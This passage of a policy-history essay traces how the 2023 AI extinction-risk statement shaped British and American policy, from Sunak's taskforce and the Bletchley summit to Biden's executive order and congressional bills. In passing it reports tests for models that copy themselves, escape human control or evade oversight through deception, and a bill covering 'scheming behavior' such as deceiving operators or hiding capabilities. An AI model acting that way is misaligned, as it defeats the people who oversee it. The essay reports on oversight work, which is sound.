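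Civil servants therefore knew about existential risk before the statement and planned to monitor it, but they proposed no measure aimed at it. They also noted that researchers disagreed about how foundation models work, what risks they pose and even what they can do. (Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks.) Sunak later used the same uncertainty as an argument against legislating.

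On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had handled COVID-19 vaccines. It had first mentioned the taskforce in March, in an update of its foreign and defence policy. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, shows that the purpose was largely economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models and to use them widely. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

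Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would also prioritise the safety and reliability of these systems, which she called the greatest capability Britain could develop. She reasoned that the public and businesses would not adopt AI with confidence unless they trusted it. Until the taskforce had a chair, Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research funding agency, advised ministers.

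By the time Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a month later, the emphasis had started to change. The UK Government's record of the meeting still covers public services and economic benefits, but officials also wrote that the taskforce would develop approaches to AI safety to inform international ones, and that Britain was well placed to lead international discussion of "guardrails". They did not mention a summit or any agreement to let the government test the companies' models.

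That month, Hinton had left Google, the White House had held its own meeting with AI executives, and the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had discussed AI in Hiroshima. Any of these events could have affected Sunak's view before the statement came out.

### The public response

On 30 May Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be worried by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them. He cited the previous week's meeting with the company heads as evidence that he was already acting. He had also raised AI at the G7 and planned to raise it with President Biden the following week.

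Sunak presented the statement as support for something he was already doing, and he did not promise any new measure that day. The next morning, Hayward (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" in a New Statesman article, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

The UK government announced the summit on 7 June, when Sunak was in Washington. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, referred to the statement without naming it, saying that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This understated the number of signatories, which was more than 350, and left out the word "extinction".

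The officials also justified the summit by citing the G7's agreement on a shared approach, Sunak's conversations with business and political leaders, and existing work at other international bodies. They said leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act more quickly, and they used the release to promote new investment by American technology companies. The warning was one part of a broader case for Britain as a place to develop and govern AI.

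Some observers thought the statement had prompted the government to act. On the day of the announcement, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that recent claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. This was a natural inference from the order of public events, but he did not claim inside knowledge.

Eight days is enough time to decide to hold an international summit, even if it is not much time to plan one. The announcement committed Britain to little more than holding it, with no date beyond "this autumn", no venue and no guest list. Sunak also needed some news for his trip to Washington, which he had arranged before the statement came out. The dates therefore fit either a decision made in early June or one made in May that Sunak saved for the visit.

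The change in the taskforce is easier to follow. In April, ministers had announced its £100 million for infrastructure and public services. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and that the same £100 million meant Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. He also announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

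Six days later the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. In April he had written a widely read Financial Times article warning about a race to "God-like AI". The government wrote in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would concentrate on safety research in the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

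The taskforce and its budget came before the statement, but the statement may have helped change the taskforce's purpose. That change had begun by 24 May, when officials gave the taskforce a role in international safety work, and it went much further in June. Hogarth's appointment seems at least as important as the statement, because he had been making the same argument for months and now had £100 million to act on it.

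Hogarth also cited the statement in June as part of his case for AI specialists to join the taskforce. In September, when the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, the Center for AI Safety became one of its partner organisations. Bengio joined as an adviser, and David Krueger, who had suggested the statement's one-sentence format, became one of the taskforce's first researchers.

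These appointments are the most direct connection between the statement and British policy. The appointees had publicised the problem without proposing a remedy, and they were now helping a government develop one. The taskforce might have recruited them for their expertise even without the statement, but the statement had made their concern much better known in the preceding months.

### The puzzle in TIME's account

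TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes Sunak's meeting with the three executives in Downing Street more fully. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, he surprised them by turning to the risks. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. TIME also reports that he invited them to the summit and persuaded each to let the taskforce test models before release.

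The declaration sounds exactly like the statement, but the meeting took place on 24 May and the statement appeared on 30 May.

TIME seems to be describing the documented meeting of 24 May rather than a later one. It places the event in May, a month after the taskforce's launch and about three weeks before the London Tech Week speech. The government launched the taskforce on 24 April, exactly one month before the documented meeting, and Sunak gave the speech 19 days after it. A meeting held after the statement's publication would have taken place at most 13 days before the speech.

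Sunak may have known about the statement before it was published. The organisers collected signatures before publication, so the executives may already have signed by the 24 May meeting, and one of them or an adviser could have shown him the text. If so, the statement began to influence the British government before it was public, and it may even be why officials listed "existential threats" in their record of the meeting. That influence would have come from three executives' willingness to sign rather than from press coverage or public opinion.

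Alternatively, the witnesses may have misremembered. TIME published its account almost 20 months later. By then, the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war had become a familiar summary of what these executives believed, and people who remembered Sunak asking about extreme risks could easily have added the declaration to that memory. In that case, Sunak was already worried enough to question the executives without having seen the statement, and its publication a week later supported his view.

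TIME's sources may also have combined two conversations into one. Officials and the companies were negotiating over access to models in early June, and Sunak could have asked about the signatures in a call that has no public record. In that case, the statement would have prompted his question, though perhaps not his earlier interest in the subject.

It is unlikely that the witnesses were thinking of the pause letter, since none of the three executives had signed it.

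Misremembering is the simplest explanation, because it fits both dates and doesn't require a private channel. Advance knowledge is still quite plausible, since hundreds of people had seen the text before it came out. A briefing note for the meeting or an email from one of the companies could settle the question, but neither seems to be public.

The invitation matters more than the question about signatures. If TIME is right that on 24 May Sunak invited the executives to a summit, he was planning it before the statement was published, and only a private copy of the statement could have led to it. If the invitation came from a later conversation, the published statement could have contributed to the decision. The official record does not mention a summit, but this is weak evidence against the invitation, since governments often save such news for a bigger occasion.

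### Other reasons for Sunak's interest

Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, told a reporter that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the pause letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". His comments appeared in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) on the eve of the summit.

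The timing fits reasonably well, since the pause letter came out in March and Sunak's language changed between April and June. But ministers launched a taskforce devoted largely to adoption a month after the letter, which suggests they were not immediately alarmed by it. Sunak did not mention the letter in his June or October speeches, whereas he quoted the later statement in full. He had good reason to prefer the statement, because the letter called for a halt that his government did not support. Tudorache was also defending the EU's approach against Britain's, so he had some interest in describing the British as late and reactive.

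Critics of the government pointed to its advisers. People working in or near government were sympathetic to the concerns of effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford and tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and its donors had funded the Center for AI Safety and several of the taskforce's other partners. At an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023, Clifford encouraged people who cared about AI safety to take government jobs or secondments. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, said that talk of existential risk had been on the fringes of credible discussion six months earlier and was distracting policymakers from present harms.

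The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy and said that Clifford was "not part of the core" movement. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who does identify as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had petitioned the government about existential risks for years and that he was not sure they had become any better at it. He thought that the world had got worse. His account is more credible because he could have claimed a success.

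If Belfield is right, the advisers help to explain what happened after Sunak became interested, but not why he became interested in 2023 rather than 2021. In Kingdon's terms, they had proposals and trained people ready when the problem became prominent. They did not get everything they wanted. In July, two think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked with academics and AI company staff on a paper that explored licences for the most powerful models. One of the think tanks presented it in Downing Street, but the government did not adopt licensing.

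Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave a more mundane explanation. He said that Sunak had chosen existential risk for the summit to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7, which published a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit began. White was a government official explaining a decision after the fact, but his answer was less flattering than saying that Sunak chose the subject because it was the gravest danger. It explains why the summit concentrated on extreme risks, though not why Britain wanted to hold a summit.

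Britain's position after leaving the EU helps explain that. ITPro Today reported that observers thought a deeply unpopular government, facing an election, was using the summit to regain influence and attract investment. Ministers were fairly open about part of this. They advertised Brexit as an advantage in the summit announcement, and on 12 June Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The record of 24 May already includes the claim that Britain was well placed to lead, so the ambition came before the statement's publication.

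These explanations are compatible. The prime minister wanted an international role for Britain and found a subject that the G7 had not covered. New AI systems were worrying people, and some of his advisers had been thinking about extreme risks for years. Only the statement gave him a short public text, signed by scientists and the heads of the main companies, that justified treating the subject as urgent. He would probably have pursued some form of leadership on AI safety without it, but it is much less certain that he would have made extreme risk so central or announced the summit as early as June.

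### From one sentence to a programme

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society in London, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The government released its own analysis of AI risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak used this analysis to describe particular dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

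He quoted the statement immediately after naming that last danger. He then said that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious, and because they had a responsibility to listen when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk. The company heads' signatures were therefore important to his case, although critics saw them as a reason for suspicion.

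The statement contained no specific policies, so Rishi Sunak drew on other work to decide what to do. In the government's response to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the technology department credited research reports by its own staff and by the Government Office for Science, the prime minister's scientific advisory office. It wrote that these reports had "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. One of them was a discussion paper called *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. Papers like this had to turn a general fear of extinction into a list of harmful things a model might help someone do, which other governments could discuss and researchers could test.

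In the speech, Sunak made three proposals that went beyond the statement. The first was an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The taskforce had already recruited experts and negotiated access to models, so the institute would mostly make an existing operation permanent.

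He also proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Finally, he wanted the countries at the summit to agree on a first international statement about the nature of AI's risks.

Sunak rejected new laws for the time being. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly on principle and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The statement was compatible with this choice, since it had not asked for regulation. Tudorache found it absurd to identify a substantial risk and then do nothing about it. That was somewhat unfair, because Britain was building the capacity to test models. But Sunak's position left the companies free to release a model even if the government's tests found a serious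 danger.

### What the summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to its main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration the following year.

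The Bletchley Declaration's strongest warning is of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and failures to control models that do not act as their makers intended. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

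*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported two weeks earlier that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and they agreed to the phrase. Governments that doubted the extinction scenario could still accept it because a catastrophe can be far smaller than extinction, such as a cyberattack that disables a country's hospitals. The wording was weaker than the statement's, but adopting it commits governments more than signing the statement commits a professor.

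The countries also gave considerable space to other subjects, describing AI's benefits and listing concerns such as bias, privacy, transparency and human rights before they turned to frontier AI. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that the early signs had suggested an almost exclusive focus on distant harms. She thought organisers had widened the summit's scope late in the process to include nearer-term risks. She welcomed this, although civil society groups had complained in an open letter that the summit still neglected them.

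The countries promised little that anyone could enforce. They resolved to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies in their own countries, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also promised to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. Øvald expects vague commitments like these from an agenda window.

Sunak announced three further results. AI companies agreed to let governments test models before release, the taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, and Bengio, who had signed the statement, agreed to chair the scientific report. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the testing agreement differed from the promise that three of the companies had made in June. Britain was no longer acting alone. Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened, and Vice President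 Harris announced an American safety institute during it.

TIME reported that Downing Street and the companies had agreed in June on a promise of "early or priority access" without settling the technical details. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and modify a copy of the model, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials soon realised they could run the tests they wanted by sending messages to a model, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

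This created a different problem, because the companies could watch tests that ran on their own computers. Some researchers feared that a company might use what it learned to make a model hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the institute agreed not to enter classified information. Its scientists could instead ask about a harmless virus. If a model gave expert advice, they could infer that it could also help with a dangerous one.

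The statement's organisers had named a danger but provided none of this detail. The institute's staff had to work out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how to measure them and how to get permission to do so.

### What lasted

The institute became the summit's most lasting result. It had £100 million in public funding, about ten times as much as its American counterpart, according to TIME. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public release. Its researchers checked whether the models could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyberattacks, and looked for signs that they could escape human control. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that the tests could find dangers but could not rule them all out. The institute often kept its results private, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had changed anything in response.

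The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) called it "highly effective", crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting technical experts to government on lower salaries than companies pay. Ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help. But the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought its access to models was under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) also described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

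Bengio's team also continued the scientific report, publishing an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report is the closest thing to the climate panel that Sunak had in mind, and it gives governments a detailed account of evidence and disagreement that the one-sentence statement could not provide.

Bletchley had put extreme risks on the agenda of an international meeting, but they did not remain the top priority at the summits that followed. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that followed on from Bletchley, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The organisers had already dropped "safety" from the title, calling the meeting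 the "AI Seoul Summit". Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its final declaration. New Delhi hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

Sunak had decided not to legislate, but Labour, which defeated his party in the July 2024 general election, had promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after the election, Parliament had not passed any such law. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in November 2026 that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

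The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it was not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a company disagreed about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including that the government could not demand access to models or halt their deployment, and that companies did not have to report incidents. Sunak had chosen not to adopt these powers and reporting requirements in 2023.

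On 12 October 2026 the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that the package included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) described him as wanting Britain "in the driving seat", which was much the same ambition Sunak had in 2023.

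While Sunak had relied on a warning from scientists and executives about what AI might do, Burnham could cite signs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also had advice from the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded. Its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the day he spoke. The Straits Times reported the institute's view that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

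## How the White House and Congress responded

President Biden seems never to have quoted the statement in public, whereas Sunak quoted it in full. Biden's spokesman answered one question about it the day after it came out. Over the next five months, Biden's officials obtained promises from AI companies and wrote a long executive order, but neither the promises nor the order contains the word "extinction". Congress held hearings and closed forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios", but passed no law on the subject. The statement's influence is harder to find in Washington than in London, and a well-funded group of policy advisers had already been making a similar case in Washington before the statement appeared.

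### Two questions in the briefing room

On 30 March 2023, soon after the pause letter made headlines, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI. She replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with many of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted an expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from Jean-Pierre and others in the room. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

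On 31 May another reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the Center for AI Safety's warning of human extinction seriously. According to the White House transcript, Kirby said the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office. He mentioned the recent meeting with company heads and Biden's wish for a partnership with industry, and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

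Jean-Pierre and Kirby gave similar answers, although Jean-Pierre laughed at first. Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, and she was laughing at least partly at his delivery. A moment later she said, "We are taking this very seriously." Kirby did not repeat the word "extinction". Both pointed to work the administration had already started, and neither announced anything new.

Still, the tone had changed, and the statement is only one possible reason. Doocy had quoted one man from a small institute, whereas the reporter in May could point to a list headed by famous scientists and company executives. The May question was also easier to answer yes to. Doocy had asked whether the government would regulate, in response to a letter that demanded a halt to some AI development. Kirby only had to say that he took a warning seriously, which committed the government to nothing.

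Officials also had two months between the briefings to prepare. In March, Jean-Pierre referred Fox News to the National Security Council for further comment, but the council had not provided any more than 24 hours later. By the end of May, the council's spokesman had an answer ready, based mainly on a meeting held before the statement came out. The briefings therefore suggest that extinction had become a more respectable subject in the White House, but they are weak evidence that the statement caused the change.

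### What Washington had already begun

The White House science office published the Blueprint in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. The Blueprint set out five voluntary principles for addressing present harms: safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine.

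Extinction also had a small place in federal policy. In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation. It defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and listed threats from emerging technologies along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Congress had therefore voted for much the same comparison five months before the statement, although few people noticed. On 23 May 2023, the White House also mentioned in passing an existential risk from artificial general intelligence in an update to its plan for AI research.

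Most of the visible government activity on AI in May 2023 did not concern extinction risk. When Vice President Harris met the heads of AI companies on 4 May, the administration announced $140 million for new AI research institutes and a public event at which hackers would test the companies' models. It also promised draft rules for the government's own use of AI.

On 16 May, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. One standard he suggested was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking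 of the effect on jobs, and Altman discussed jobs in his reply.

That exchange took place two weeks before the statement. A senator with a strong interest in AI had interpreted a plain warning of extinction as a point about employment. The statement made such a reading much harder because it mentioned extinction alongside nuclear war. Licences, audits and tests for self-copying were all under discussion before it appeared, so its clearest potential contribution in Washington was to how people understood the problem.

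### From Biden's June remarks to the July commitments

Biden came closest to addressing the statement's subject on 1 June, two days after its release, in a speech to graduates of the Air Force Academy. He told them that he had met eight leading AI scientists in his office and that some were very worried AI could "overtake human thinking". He attributed the worry to people he had met rather than to the statement's signatories, though the timing suggests a link. When reporters had asked him on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he said that it remained to be seen and that it could be.

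A week after the Academy speech, Biden and Sunak appeared together at the White House, where Sunak said they had agreed to work together on AI safety, according to ITPro Today. On 20 June Biden met AI experts and campaigners in San Francisco and spoke about risks to society, the economy and national security. He mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation, and said that systems should be safe before companies release them. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. His guests included Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on racial bias in facial recognition, and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media.

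On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would also guard unreleased model weights against theft, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to label AI-generated content, and publish their models' capabilities and limitations. Finally, they promised to study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helped with problems such as cancer and climate change.

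The detailed text goes further on testing. The companies agreed to look for ways a model could help people develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, control physical equipment, or copy itself. A model that can copy itself could be hard to shut down, which is one way of losing control. Altman had recommended testing for self-copying to the Senate in May, before the statement came out.

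Meta joined these commitments although none of its leaders had signed the statement. It evidently did not have to accept the extinction argument to promise tests for weapons and self-copying, so the other companies' signatures are less likely to explain the commitments. Biden's officials had been negotiating with the companies since the spring. A voluntary promise suited both sides because the companies accepted no legal penalties and the White House did not need Congress.

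### The executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In its opening section he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. He directed agencies to work on subjects including civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, immigration of skilled workers and the government's own use of AI. ITPro Today contrasted this focus on "tangible problems" with Sunak's talk of losing control of AI completely.

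The contrast is real, but it leaves out the part of the order nearest to the statement. The drafters created a category called "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. They gave three examples of what such a model might do:

- make it much easier for people without expertise to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
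- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
- evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That was roughly five times outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4, so the duty would mainly cover future models. For models trained mostly on biological data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

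Loss of control appeared in only one clause of one definition in the order, and the words "extinction" and "existential" did not appear at all. Officials named dangers that someone could test for, as officials at Bletchley did two days later.

Biden's aides did not give the statement a role in their accounts of what moved him. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House's work on AI, told the Associated Press on the day Biden signed his executive order on AI that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and of his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from a three-second recording. Biden had also watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about.

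Reed knew the president's thinking and had little reason to invent the film night. But aides offer reporters this kind of anecdote on the day of a signing, and it concerns Biden's mood more than the drafting. The demonstrations of fake images and voices match the order's opening section well but do not explain its reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Ben Buchanan, the White House's former special adviser on AI, gave a different account in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He said he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, and he talked mainly about the speed of progress, national security and competition with China. This fits the record of the Biden administration, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. An official with these concerns would not have needed a public statement to convince him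 that powerful models mattered.

### How Congress took up the subject

Senators from both parties were interested in AI before the statement. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, told Fox News in March that AI activities should meet the same ethics and privacy standards as other activities. Gary Peters, the Democratic chair of the Senate Homeland Security committee, had already held one hearing on AI and planned a series.

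Ted Lieu's record shows why it is hard to credit a bill to the statement. Lieu was the only member of the House whose name appeared on the list of signatories in its first days. On 20 June 2023, three weeks after the statement's release, he and two colleagues introduced a bill for a national commission on AI. But he had already announced his plan for a commission in a New York Times article in January, and in April he had co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Neither bill became law.

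Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer gave extinction risk more formal attention. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and campaigners. Most dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The eighth, on 6 December, was called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". By Kingdon's definition, Schumer put the problem on the Senate's agenda by setting aside an afternoon for it.

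In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" for AI policy. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and asked committees to consider when models should have to be tested before release. They proposed no binding rule on catastrophic risk themselves.

A month before the roadmap, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues from both parties had proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models. The oversight would cover only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. They turned the proposal into a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended days later.

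Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress cited the statement in hearings, speeches or bills, so it is impossible to say whether such citations were common or faded after a few months. A count would need careful reading, because members often refer to "experts" or "scientists" who fear extinction without naming a source. These references may come from the statement, the pause letter, a television interview with Hinton or a staff member's briefing.

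### Advisers who were there first

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described another way for worries about extinction to reach Congress. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for technology fellowships run by a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The programme paid the salaries of fellows working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows such arrangements.

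The placements were well chosen if the aim was to influence AI law. Schumer's three main partners on AI, senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two of the fellows at the first Insight Forum, which Schumer had closed to journalists and the public.

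On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another policy network. He sent the email six weeks before the statement and almost a month before Altman recommended licences to the Senate. Alstott wrote that he had already shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the contents of the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not final.

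In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for AI law that included licensing. The same month Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, especially from biological weapons. Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He later led the April 2024 proposal.

The network may also have shaped the executive order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in writing it, citing a recording of an internal meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. The provisions RAND advanced included the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. If the report is right, the section of the order closest to the statement's concerns came from people who were working on the problem before the statement appeared. Jason Matheny, RAND's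 chief executive, had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, where Alstott had also worked, so they could get officials' attention without the statement.

The people involved rejected the idea of a coordinated campaign. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or assign fellows to offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document partly undercuts his account. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions.

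Zwetsloot also argued that Congress relied on fellows because it employed too few people with technical knowledge, a point on which supporters and critics agreed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint, called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would spend its brief attention on such risks, since lawmakers tended to get "one shot" at a technology before moving on.

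The advisers' work explains what Washington put in writing better than the statement does. They had proposals, access and an early start, which Kingdon's model requires and the statement lacked. But Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, so the same foundation supported both the organisers of the statement and many of the people who followed it up. The statement may also have helped the advisers by making their subject sound less eccentric to senators hearing about it for the first time, though nobody involved seems to have described this effect on the record.

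Their success was also limited. Congress passed none of the bills on catastrophic risk, including licensing, and the executive order, where they may have achieved most, could be revoked by a later president.

### The repeal

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which the party said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not finished a proposed regulation that would have made the companies' reports routine. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

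The repeal ended the companies' duty to report, but some of the work continued. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" much as Britain had. In its AI Action Plan the following month, it still wanted the centre to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials who had no interest in warnings of extinction were concerned about these specific dangers.

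Some members of Congress kept pursuing the broader problem. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill covers incidents such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", which includes a system deceiving its operators or hiding what it can do. BillTrack50 lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that month. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI.

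### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

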